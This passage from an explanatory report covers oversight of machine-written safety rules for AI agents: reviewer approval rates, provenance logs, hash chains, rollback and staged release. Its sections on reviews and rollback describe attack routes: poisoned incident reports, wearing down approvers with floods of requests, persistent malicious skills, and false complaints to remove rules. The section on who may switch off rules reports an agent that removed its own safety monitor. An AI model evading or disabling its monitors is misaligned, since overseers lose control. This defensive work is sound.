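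The participants tended to approve the rules. They were usually right about valid rules but usually wrong about rules that allowed the team to lose, and they were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People familiar with formal logic did somewhat better but were especially prone to overconfidence.

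Reviewers of safety rules may do better than 45%, because the rules in this experiment described movement over time, which is harder to follow than most of AutoSpec's conditions. Siu and colleagues also found that none of the 25 papers they looked at that called formal rules interpretable had tested this on people other than their authors.

### Why reviewers approve too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46%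 when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, adds that people defer more when a recommendation is hard to check, and that explanations don't reliably help. Both problems apply to rule review, because a rule that may affect thousands of future actions is hard to check by reading, and a language model can write a fluent justification for any draft.

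The most direct evidence about AI agents comes from permission prompts, which ask a user to approve an action before a coding agent takes it. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts in March 2026 and 97% by August. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated guardrail, blocked 89% of the same commands.

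The testers caught only one dangerous command in seven. That makes human review a weak safeguard, even allowing that the testers had less to lose than ordinary users, because they were not working on their own projects, and that Anthropic was making the case for its own automated product.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of failures involving agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains.

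Users also create rules to avoid the prompts, and these can be far too permissive. Anthropic found that many users had allowed any Python command, which lets the agent do almost anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls "always allow" the most common way products reduce fatigue and the worst for long-term security, since every click adds to what the agent may do without asking. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A monitor that learns its rules from such approvals would mistake fatigue or pressure for trust.

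Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people do better when they set rules in advance. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. The second decided only on actions that a model referred to them. The third first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

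The third group stopped only 40% of the excess actions, compared with 60% for the first group and 54% for the second. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group.

The difference between the second and third groups is uncertain, because Yan added people to the third group after random assignment had ended and the difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. An action also counted as "excess" if it fell outside the assigned task, even if people wanted it. All 31 people in the third group who were asked about a call to the airport to confirm the flight approved it, and they may have welcomed the help. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that people become stricter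 when they write the rules themselves.

### Can human oversight make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies. The most demanding ones require that officials can override the algorithm, understand how it works, and avoid relying on it too much.

Green finds little evidence that any of these requirements works. US judges can already override risk scores, but they often do so to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing, and they do this more often to Black defendants. Explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the computer's work.

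The other half of the argument is that a promise of human oversight makes a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who was supposed to catch it. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. An engineer who approves 40 machine-written rules in an afternoon could be blamed in the same way if one of them stops the company's builds.

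Green's evidence applies only partly to safety rules, because it concerns officials who judge individual cases alongside an algorithm. Someone reviewing a rule makes one decision that covers many cases, so they can spend hours on it and replay old logs. Green would still allow human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval. A company could at least adopt the requirement for evidence and, before relying on its reviewers, measure whether they find bad rules.

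### Better reviews

The simplest way to measure what sign-off catches is to do what Anthropic did with its testers and plant some bad rules among the real drafts. If reviewers approve most of them, their approval is weak evidence that a rule is good. However, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) notes that planted errors can overstate how many real ones reviewers find.

Asking for fewer reviews probably helps. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the agent's plans. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but they show that people push back when the question is worth their attention. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approvers with assumed levels of fatigue and similarly found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. An attacker could also wear down the simulated approvers by flooding them with requests, which always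 worked when there was no limit on requests and worked about half the time when there was. A system that drafts safety rules should therefore merge similar drafts and limit how many it submits each day.

Reviewers also need a list of the decisions that change when old cases are replayed under the new rule. They will notice a problem faster by seeing hundreds of newly blocked package installations than by studying the rule's wording. The list should mark which mistakes are hard to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends this for permission prompts, with stronger warnings or extra confirmation for irreversible actions.

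A second human reviewer, like a second model, adds little if they make the same mistakes as the first. The second reviewer should therefore decide before seeing the first one's verdict, and both should probably look at the evidence before they read the model's argument for the rule. It also helps if one of them works on the team the rule will affect.

Finally, a reviewer must be able to reject a draft rule. Reviewers need time and authority to do this, and a draft that nobody has approved or rejected should stay inactive. As Green's judges show, people can use the power to reject badly, but without it a review only notifies them of the draft. The software must also enforce a rejection, which it can't do if the program that drafts the rules can also activate them.

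### Which reviews can be skipped?

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to enforce approvals for irreversible actions, such as merging an agent's code into a company's main repository. A separate program holds the credential needed for the action and uses it only if the approval matches the exact item and the policy in force. If a company activated safety rules this way, nobody could approve one version of a rule and then put another into service.

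The design also lets software skip some reviews by reusing an earlier decision when the same case comes up again, or by applying a written exception, such as one for code changes that affect only documentation. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed about 271,000 recorded cases to see how many reviews this would have avoided and how often the result would have differed from what a person had decided.

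| Work under review | Reviews skipped | Disagreement among skipped cases |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes written by AI agents | 8.5% | About 1% |
| Machine translations | 25.0% | About 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | About 38% |

For code, skipping a few reviews made very little difference. For translations, Bindschaedler and colleagues traced half of the disagreement to one exception. It covered short passages on low-risk subjects that had passed automatic checks, and people had decided differently in about 63% of the cases it added. The checks covered the glossary, length and structure, but not whether a sentence read naturally. The writing suggestions had no exceptions, so their disagreements came entirely from reusing earlier decisions. Evidently people often respond differently when they see the same text again.

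A disagreement isn't necessarily a mistake, since an editor may polish a translation that was already acceptable. The recorded decision may also be wrong, and Bindschaedler and colleagues stress that a valid approval doesn't establish that the reviewer was right. Still, the translation exception looked sensible as written, and only a comparison with real decisions showed how far it departed from them.

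*Counting the Bandages* suggests that before a company stops reviewing a whole class of safety rules, it should have about 3/q audits of that class without an error, where q is the highest error rate the company would accept. The same calculation applies to false alarms. A company that would tolerate one bad rule in 100 needs about 300 clean audits of that kind of rule. Few companies will write so many similar rules, so most should keep reviewing them.

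### Incident, rule text or release?

A reviewer can approve the incident that software will use to draft a rule, the text of the rule, or the rule's deployment. Each approval catches different mistakes.

| What the person approves | Mistakes a reviewer can catch | Mistakes a reviewer will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The incident | False or planted reports, and harmless events reported as harm | A bad rule drafted from a real incident |
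| The rule text | Obvious overreach, missing exceptions, and conflicts with company policy or the law | Side effects on work the reviewer doesn't know about |
| The release, with a list of changed decisions | Blocked legitimate work, and regressions on old threats | Harm to work that the test cases don't include |

Having a person confirm that the reported incident happened is the best protection against poisoned feedback. A planted report that one team's unusual deployment script caused a leak could pass every automated test, but a reviewer who phones the team will learn that nothing leaked. This check matters most when customers or other outsiders can submit reports.

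The leak behind "block network calls" really happened, so the incident would pass review. A reviewer would reject the rule's text only if they remembered that builds download packages. Approval of the release is the best protection here, because the list would show the failed installations if the logs include some. Rules drafted from a few incidents usually fail by being too broad, so this is probably the review to keep if a company can run only one and trusts the source of its reports.

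Having a person approve a rule's text works well for rules that express a choice, such as who may receive salary data, because logs show what people did but not what the company wants to permit. Approval is also useful for rules that allow something, where one missing condition can permit far more than intended. It requires a rule that people can read, so it doesn't help with a guardrail like Sangfor's.

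Sangfor's human reviewers are positioned to stop poisoned reports, but the company relies mostly on an F1 threshold to catch overblocking, and that threshold could miss a good deal of it. People already spend about two hours on each threat, so the company could reasonably add half an hour for someone to read a sample of the harmless requests that the new version would block and the old one allowed.

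## What must be recorded about each rule?

Some bad rules will pass any review, so people need to be able to work out later what a rule did and how it came into force. Suppose the rule against credential leaks blocks a deployment script and delays a team's release. The table shows a provenance record, with invented entries, that would answer the team's questions.

| Question | Entry in the record |
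|---|---|
| Which rule is this? | "credential-egress", version 3, with a hash of its exact text |
| What does it do? | Refuses any script that reads a credential and contacts an outside host, except a supplier's login server |
| Which cases led to it? | Leaks 118 and 121, false alarm 119 (a failed package installation) |
| What came before it? | Version 1, "block network calls", withdrawn. Version 2, rejected because it stopped logins to the supplier |
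| What drafted it? | The model's name and exact version, its settings, and a hash of the full prompt |
| How did it do in tests? | Refused both known leaks and none of 3,000 harmless actions. No wrong refusals in three days of shadow mode |
| Who approved it? | M. Okafor, security engineer, March 10, 2026, 13:52 |
| Where and when was it in force? | The web team's coding agents, from March 10, 2026, 14:10, still active |
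| What would a rollback restore? | Rule set 41 |

The rejected version is worth keeping because software that drafts rules may propose it again.

The team also needs a log entry for the refusal itself. It might read "March 17, 16:20; deployment script; rule set 42; credential-egress version 3; reads a credential: yes; contacts an outside host: yes; refused." If the script had contacted the company's own new server, the team could tell from this entry that the monitor had misclassified the server. Without the recorded yes-or-no answers, the team might rewrite a rule that was working correctly.

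### Fields that are easy to leave out

*ANNEAL* (Hakim, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a format for such records. ANNEAL repairs an agent's knowledge of how to do its tasks and does not write safety rules, but its records need similar information. In one example, an agent fails to book a hotel because company policy blocks the payment card, and ANNEAL adds a check for blocked cards.

For each change, ANNEAL records the component that proposed it, the inputs, the context, a reason, the time and a link to the log of the original failure. It also stores instructions for undoing the change. The published format has no separate fields for the version of the model that drafted the change, the test results or the approver's name.

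ANNEAL combines human approval and successful use in one trust score, which hides the approval. Each change scores (s + 2) / (s + f + 3), where s is the number of successes and f the number of failures, so a new change starts at 2/3. A person's approval adds five successes, which raises the score to 7/8, just as five successful uses would. A safety rule's record should list approvals separately from successful uses, because an approval is a person's opinion of the rule rather than evidence of how it works.

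### Hashes, chains and signatures

A content hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing even one character changes the code, so a team that stores the hash of an approved rule can later check that the rule in force is the same text. The hash does not show whether the rule is good, and it gives no protection against someone who can replace both the file and the stored hash.

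It matters exactly what the hash covers. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes open-source software that records agents' runs and lets people verify the records. Before version 0.106, the software's combined hash for a set of files covered their contents but not their names. In a rule's record, a similar gap might let someone pass off a rejected draft as the approved one.

An append-only log accepts new entries but no edits to old ones. A hash chain makes edits detectable by including the previous hash in each new one:

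hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

where eᵢ is entry number i and H is the hash function. If entry 40 records an approval and someone later changes the approver's name, h₄₀ and every later hash change too.

However, a person who controls the whole log can recalculate all the hashes. They can also delete the last ten entries, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. The company should therefore regularly send the latest hash to someone who cannot edit the log. Checking a long log is fast. NovaFabric, which combines the hashes in its signing log into a tree, takes about 1.2 to 2 seconds per million entries.

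A digital signature shows that someone with a particular secret key signed exactly this text, but not who was using the key or whether they read the rule. NovaFabric therefore reports how firmly each key is tied to an identity. Its two-person approval procedures depend on a list of who owns each key. Before version 0.107, one of these procedures created a key for any new name, so one person could approve their own proposal by entering a second name.

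Similarly, a timestamp is only as trustworthy as the service that issued it, because anyone can set up a timestamping service and sign whatever time they like.

None of these methods can reveal an unlogged event. By default, NovaFabric lets the agent continue if recording fails, and notes the gaps it detects. If every decision must be logged, the guardrail should write the log entry before it lets an action proceed.

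### Replaying a decision

If each decision's log entry includes a hash of the whole rule set, software can load those exact rules and repeat the decision. This works well for logical conditions like VEPA's because they always give the same answer for the same recorded fields and software version.

Rules written as sentences are harder to replay because the log must also identify the judging model's exact version, its settings, the full prompt and any rules or past cases that the software retrieved for that decision. Even then, if another company provides the model, it may have changed. Seyedkazemi Ardebili regards running the same prompt a month later as a new experiment, not a reproduction.

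NovaFabric can instead rerun the agent's program, supplying the recorded responses from models and tools. By default, the replay fails if the program makes a call that has no recorded response. The replay shows what the program did with those responses, but it cannot show whether the model would give the same ones again or what the agent would have done under a different rule.

The log should also distinguish "the rules allowed this" from "no rules were checked". If NovaFabric's separate policy program is missing, it issues a warning and allows nearly every request. A log that recorded only "allowed" would make the two situations look the same.

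### An accurate record of a mistake

The record should label the reason for each rule as the model's account and keep the original trace beside it, because that account may be false. For example, the model that drafted a rule might have written that the agent sent a key to an attacker, when the server was the company's own test machine. Hashes and signatures can detect changes to that sentence, but they can't show whether it was true.

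A record can also name an approved rule that was already out of date while its replacement awaited approval. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. People wrote the policies, and a person had to approve each new version before the agents could use it. The company accepted this delay as a deliberate control. The agents logged each policy document they consulted, a hash of its version and the time.

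The compliance team stopped requiring extra identity checks for applicants above a certain credit score. The new version of the rule was still waiting for approval, so the agents kept demanding the checks. Internal auditors discovered the problem, which the company's monitoring had missed. Guda and colleagues blame the approval step for the failure in one place, but elsewhere they say the company introduced that step afterwards as the remedy.

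In either case, logging only the approved version would not have revealed the mistake. Guda and colleagues suggest that the software should send affected cases to a person while a newer version is awaiting approval. To do this for safety rules, a company would have to record when someone requested a change as well as when it was approved.

The company's tools kept records but left out the applicant's case number, so auditors could not connect the records to trace a decision back to the documents behind it. Engineers had to change and retest every tool to add the number. Guda and colleagues also propose numbering the events within each case, so that a missing entry leaves a visible gap.

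### Rules with several ancestors

LiSA merges similar rules, VEPA splits broad ones, and HARD rewrites its whole policy every round, so a rule may derive from several others. Each version's record should therefore list all its parent rules and the incidents that led to them.

Listing the incidents behind each rule would prevent the double counting that can occur when LiSA merges rules. Suppose one rule came from incidents 1 to 5 and another from incidents 3 to 6. If software merges them and adds their counts, the new rule appears to have nine supporting cases when it has only six. If incident 4 turns out to be a report planted by an attacker, software can also use these lists to find every rule that relied on it.

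The links are less informative when a model rewrites a whole policy. Comparing two versions shows what changed, as it does for OpenAI's Model Spec, but not which incident prompted each change. It is safer to record the entire old policy and all the new incidents as ancestors of the new policy. The model can suggest which incident explains which sentence, but the record should mark these suggestions as guesses.

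When an item in ANNEAL has accumulated more than 50 edits, the software combines them into one, resets the trust score and tests the result again. A company that combines edits to its safety rules this way should archive the original entries, since an investigator may need one of them.

### Rules stored in a model's weights

A guardrail like Sangfor's has no rule text to record. The company can store hashes of the model's weights before and after training, the training software and settings, every training example, and the threat each example was meant to address. If the guardrail refused a question about card games, these records would show that it had been trained on examples about gambling, but not that those examples caused the refusal.

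The company could test that by retraining the guardrail without the gambling examples and asking the question again. A full round at Sangfor can take a day, so this is practical for a serious complaint but not for every refusal.

### Personal data and secrets

An incident report may contain the leaked data itself, such as a password or a patient's name. This is a problem in an append-only log, because the company may later have to delete that data. One solution is to keep the sensitive material elsewhere and put only its hash in the log. Deleting the material then leaves the log's hash chain intact, although nobody can retest the rule on that incident. ANNEAL similarly lets people delete evidence and keep the change it led to.

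A plain hash does not hide short information such as a phone number, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. The software should therefore add a long random value before hashing, and delete that value along with the data.

Another solution is to encrypt personal data and later destroy the encryption key. NovaFabric can do this only for data it encrypted when it recorded the run, and not while the company has to preserve records for a legal case. Its scanner for secrets also misses passwords and several kinds of access key, so a detailed record of a leak could expose them again. The company should therefore revoke a leaked access key before it stores the incident record.

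### Rules from other organizations

Machine-written rules can be easy to share. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that writes defenses against prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack an agent. The software stores each defense as a folder that another company could copy, containing a description, settings and sometimes code. But the paper's threat model treats the store of defenses as trusted, so it does not cover an attacker who secretly adds a bad one.

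A sender's signature would show where a rule came from, but not whether the incidents behind it were real or whether the rule suits the recipient's work. The sender may also be unable to share those incidents because they are confidential. The recipient should therefore treat the rule as a new draft and record the sender and the original version.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act contains the most relevant logging duties, but they do not apply yet and cover only systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and Guda and colleagues note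 that the same minimum applies to organizations that use the systems.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Most systems already in use by those dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The regulation's article on existing systems does not specify whether adding machine-written rules counts as a significant change. That probably depends on how much the rules alter what the system does.

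An ordinary coding agent is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. Even for systems that are, Article 12 does not explicitly require a record of which incidents led to a rule, which model drafted it or who approved it. The only systems whose logs must identify the people who verify results are those used for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for a rule that may stay active for years. A company should keep a rule's record for as long as the rule is in force, and afterwards for as long as someone might still complain about it.

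Some laws already require part of this information. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. If a machine-written rule contributed to the refusal, the lender needs to know which rule it was and what it did. In April 2026, US bank regulators revised their guidance on managing the risks of models, but Guda and colleagues point out that the new version excludes generative and agentic AI.

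## How is a bad rule withdrawn, and what cannot be undone?

An operator can withdraw a bad rule by disabling it alone, restoring the rule set that was in force before it, or removing everything software later derived from it. Disabling one rule takes seconds but often isn't enough, because a monitor that learns keeps building on its existing rules.

Suppose a key leaks on Monday and a monitor writes Rule 1, "refuse all network calls". Agents that can no longer download libraries start copying them from colleagues' shared folders. The monitor records this as an attempt to get around Rule 1 and writes Rule 2, "refuse to copy program files from shared folders". On Friday it condenses both rules into Rule 3, "hold every software installation until a person approves it". An engineer then deletes Rule 1.

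| Harmless action | Before the deletion | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Read a public documentation page | Refused by Rule 1 | Allowed |
| Download and install a library | Refused by Rule 1, held by Rule 3 | Held by Rule 3 |
| Copy a library from a shared folder | Refused by Rule 2 | Refused by Rule 2 |

Restoring last Sunday's rule set would remove all three rules, but it would also remove any good rule the monitor added that week, such as one that stops agents from deleting backups. Removing only Rule 1 and the rules derived from it would keep the backup rule, but the engineer needs a record of what each rule came from. The engineer must also relabel the false reports of evasion, or the monitor may write Rule 2 again from the same evidence. Rule 3 could stay if enough unrelated incidents support it.

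### Effects that outlive the rule

In their October 2026 survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues distinguish between blocking a harmful event, repairing its immediate cause, and repairing everything derived from that cause. They reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing what was derived. They also compared 12 groups of evaluations. None directly tests rollback, and only two test it in part.

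In SkillJack, one of the attacks in the survey, a malicious skill (a stored procedure that an agent reuses) survives after someone deletes the record it came from. In another, EVOMAL, the agent writes its own copies of a malicious skill, which hides the attacker's part in them, so a search for everything the attacker supplied could miss the copies.

Chen and colleagues recommend isolating the bad item and saving its history before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find other items derived from it. The search should cover summaries, search indexes, permissions, cached plans and documents outside the system. The operator should then replay the original incident and test again once the system has resumed learning.

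A claim of complete recovery applies only to the descendants that somebody found. If the engineer repairs Rule 2 but overlooks Rule 3, the engineer has repaired every known descendant but only half of those that exist. A weekend without incidents is weak evidence of full recovery, because Rule 3 does nothing until an agent tries to install something.

A withdrawn rule can persist in the agent's own memory, where it is easy to overlook. After dozens of refusals, an agent may have stored the lesson "package downloads are not allowed here" and stopped trying. The guardrail's log would then show no refusals, even though the rule still affects the agent's work.

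### Rules that lose their power automatically

VEPA can disable a rule without waiting for a person. A rule loses its authority when contradicting feedback raises its estimated error rate above VEPA's 5% limit. A rule with the minimum of 13 supporting events loses its authority at the first contradiction. A rule with 100 supporting events loses it at the fifth, and one with 1,000 loses it only after more than 50.

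This protects a well-tested rule from a few mistaken complaints, but it also protects a rule that has become outdated. Feedback on wrong refusals may also be scarce. If one in 50 wrongly blocked users complains, it takes about 250 wrong blocks to collect five contradictions.

Nguyen and colleagues keep the disabled rule for audits and let it continue to collect evidence, so it can become active again. This is useful if the contradictions were mistaken. But if a person withdrew the rule because company policy had changed, old evidence should not be able to reactivate it. In one of their tests, a language model was given relevant rules as context and decided the cases that no active rule covered. An operator who uses this arrangement should keep withdrawn rules out of that context, because they could still influence the model's decisions.

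Sangfor's guardrail has no separate rules to disable, so the company has to withdraw a whole version of the model. According to Ming and colleagues, every round trains a fresh model from the original base, so the company can discard a bad round with "no residue". In their overview, they say training starts from the deployed model, which would carry a bad round forward, but their detailed account and training settings both describe starting from the original base.

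Even with a fresh start, the claim holds only if the team notices the problem before the next round. Each round adds its examples to the pool used for all later training. The deployed model also affects which examples are added next. The software keeps every example that model gets wrong or is unsure about and discards many of the others, so a bad model would lead to a different set than a good one. The software that looks for unfamiliar conversations compares them with the training data, so a new threat that resembles the bad examples may no longer stand out.

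To remove the first round's influence after the sixth, Sangfor would have to delete the first round's examples and repeat the other five rounds. Each round usually takes 16 to 24 hours, so this would take 80 to 120 hours, although reusing examples the software had already generated would save some of that time.

ANNEAL, the system that repairs an agent's knowledge of its tasks, stores instructions for reversing each change. In the hotel example, the instructions are to delete the check for blocked cards and restore the previous version of the booking procedure. If a later change had improved the same procedure, restoring the old version could erase that improvement too.

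In ANNEAL, Hakim and colleagues mark a change for rollback if its trust score is below 0.3 over ten tasks. They call the rollback automatic in one place but describe only an automatic flag in another. A change that succeeds in one of ten tasks scores 0.23, so ANNEAL marks it. A change that succeeds in two scores 0.31 and stays in use despite failing 80% of the time.

Human approval makes a change even harder to remove, because it counts as five successes. An approved change that then fails ten times in a row still has a score of 0.39, and its score falls below 0.3 only after 16 consecutive failures. This is far too lenient for a safety rule, and it gives the most protection to a change that a reviewer approved by mistake.

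ANNEAL's response after a rollback is more useful. It raises the score a change needs to skip human review from 0.5 to 0.6, and the increase fades over the next 50 tasks. This is meant to stop the software from repeatedly adding and removing changes. A monitor that writes safety rules could do the same, because one bad rule is some evidence that others drafted around the same time are also bad. However, no rollback occurred in Hakim and colleagues' experiments, so the experiments did not show how well either mechanism works.

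### Two bad updates

The best public accounts of withdrawing a faulty security update at scale come from two companies whose updates caused major outages. Both companies could send new security data to many machines within minutes, though neither outage involved a rule written by an AI monitor.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for attacks, using detection patterns that the company's engineers write and send out over the internet. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released two new patterns for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024. One of them made the computers crash. CrowdStrike reversed the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27.

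CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition for this type of pattern, which listed 21 inputs, and the software on each computer, which supplied only 20. Nobody had noticed because every earlier pattern, including those used in testing, accepted any value for the 21st input. One of the new patterns required a particular value, so the software looked for an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed. The program that checked new patterns had also assumed there would be 21 inputs. CrowdStrike trusted the new patterns partly because four earlier ones of the same type had worked.

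The crash affected millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). Reversing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but computers that kept crashing could not download the correction. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online, which is within normal weekly variation.

Before the outage, CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon software in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Detection patterns had neither protection, because the company treated them as configuration data instead of code. An organization could easily make the same mistake with safety rules written as sentences. CrowdStrike has since added checks on the number of inputs and now tests every new pattern. It releases each pattern to a small group first, then to larger ones, with time to watch for crashes or a jump in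 false alarms. Customers also have more control over when and where they receive new patterns.

Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies' sites and scores each request to indicate whether it came from a bot. A machine-learning model calculates the score from a list of features, which software regenerates every five minutes and sends to every machine in the network. On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions filled the list with duplicates. The list exceeded a size limit, and the software that routes traffic failed (Cloudflare, 2025).

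Visitors to customers' websites began to see error pages at about 11:20 UTC. Some customers were still on an older version of the routing software, which did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots therefore turned away many legitimate visitors. This part of the outage most resembles a bad safety rule, because a faulty automatic update made existing rules block the wrong people.

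Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. This happened because the company was changing the database permissions gradually, so the software produced a good or bad list depending on which part of the database it used. At 14:24, the engineers stopped the software from producing new lists, then sent out an old one and restarted the routing software. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, a little over three hours after the trouble began. A backlog of login attempts then overloaded the page where customers manage their accounts, but all services had recovered by 17:06.

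If the engineers had restored the old list without stopping the software, a new bad list could have replaced it within five minutes. For the same reason, an operator should pause the program that drafts machine-written rules before restoring an earlier set.

Cloudflare said it would check its own generated files as strictly as files from users and add more switches that can turn off a feature across the whole network. The changes it published did not include releasing the feature list in stages. The company considers fast updates to the list critical because attackers change tactics quickly.

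### Releasing a rule in stages

A staged release reduces the number of harmless actions a bad rule blocks before the operator withdraws it. Suppose a guardrail checks 1,000,000 actions an hour, nearly all of them harmless, and a new rule wrongly blocks 2% of them. If the operator takes 78 minutes to withdraw the rule, as CrowdStrike did with its update, the guardrail checks 1.3 million actions in that time and wrongly blocks 26,000. If the operator had first applied the rule to only 1% of actions, it would have wrongly blocked 260.

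An operator may take longer to notice a problem in a smaller release. The table shows the number of wrong blocks if withdrawal takes 78 minutes or ten times as long.

| Share of actions covered | Withdrawn after 78 minutes | Withdrawn after 13 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26,000 | 260,000 |
| 10% | 2,600 | 26,000 |
| 1% | 260 | 2,600 |

The 1% release would do less damage than the full release unless withdrawing the rule took more than 100 times as long, which is over five days. It should also be large enough to reveal this fault, since 260 wrong blocks in 78 minutes is one every 18 seconds.

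A small release is much less likely to reveal a rarer fault. If the rule wrongly blocks 0.01% of actions, the 1% release would produce only about one wrong block in 78 minutes, and the operator would probably miss it. The full release would produce 130. Operators therefore need to keep watching at every stage.

If the first 1% contains only office assistants, it won't show that the rule breaks software builds. A better choice is a small share of each kind of work, excluding any system that can't tolerate a wrong block, such as a hospital's emergency system.

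Each agent should also stay on one rule set throughout a stage. If it switches between old and new rules from one action to the next, its failures will come and go, as they did in Cloudflare's outage. A gradual change gives little protection if its results spread everywhere. Cloudflare changed its database in stages, but each bad list went to the whole network.

### When the original threat returns

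Withdrawing a rule removes its protection along with its false alarms. If "block network calls" was the only rule that would have stopped another key from leaking, deleting it makes the same kind of leak possible again.

Let W be the number of wrong blocks per hour and a the average cost of one. Let H be the number of harmful actions per hour that only this rule stops, and b the average cost of one. Withdrawing the rule reduces the total cost if

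W × a > H × b.

The rule above wrongly blocks 20,000 actions an hour. At 50 cents each, this costs $10,000 an hour. If the rule prevents one leak every 100 hours and a leak costs $200,000, it saves only $2,000 an hour, so the operator should withdraw it. If a leak costs $2 million, the rule saves $20,000 an hour, and the operator should keep it until a better one is ready.

These figures are hard to estimate, and H may rise once attackers learn that the rule is gone. An attacker could also get a working rule withdrawn by sending false complaints about it. A person should therefore check the complaints before an important rule is removed, just as a person should confirm an incident before it leads to a new rule.

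Narrowing a rule is often better than keeping it unchanged or deleting it. An exception for package managers would remove most of the false alarms from "block network calls" and preserve some of its protection. VEPA can rewrite a rule or split it into narrower ones, and Kim and colleagues' system writes local rules where users' reports conflict. The human reviews described in *Persona Guardrail* can help show which uses to permit.

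An engineer who narrows a rule in a hurry during an outage can easily make another mistake. The narrower rule may also lack enough evidence to take effect. Suppose an active VEPA rule has 60 supporting events and two contradictions. An exception removes both contradictions, but also 50 of the supporting events. VEPA recounts the evidence for the changed rule and leaves it inactive, because it has only ten supporting events and needs 13. The operator has in effect withdrawn the rule, and should provide some other protection in the meantime, such as having a person approve any action that sends a credential to an outside host.

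### Who can switch off a rule, and for how long?

In an emergency, the engineer on duty should be able to suspend a rule without waiting for a committee. The suspension should end after a few hours unless someone responsible for security renews it, and the software should notify that person immediately. Permanent withdrawal can wait for a proper review. For a rule that allows actions, suspension is usually the cautious choice, so more people can be allowed to order it.

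The agents under supervision should not be able to withdraw rules. Chen and colleagues argue that an agent should be unable to change the credentials that enforce its limits or the records used for recovery. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor, so this precaution addresses a real risk. The program that drafts rules should also be unable to reactivate a rule that a person has withdrawn.

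Emergency changes can cause problems of their own if nobody undoes them. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies that had improvised ways around it, including who approved their emergency changes and whether they planned to undo them. A company that suspends a safety rule for an afternoon could likewise forget to restore it.

Expiry dates would help with both temporary suspensions and rules written after a single incident. The 2010 SpamAssassin date rule had no expiry date, and nobody released the correction in time. A rule drafted from one leak could expire after 30 days unless someone renews it based on new evidence. When it expires, the software could notify the rule's owner and move the rule to shadow mode, so the company would still see what it would have blocked.

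A fixed expiry date is a crude test of whether a rule still makes sense. Chen and colleagues suggest that summaries and skills should state how long they are valid and what would invalidate them, and this would suit safety rules too. For example, a rule that allows downloads from a particular server could expire when the company stops using that server. Expiry is riskier for a refusal rule that guards against a rare but serious harm, because a long period without incidents may mean that the rule is working. The company should renew such a rule unless it has a good reason to drop it.

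### Putting things right for people who were blocked

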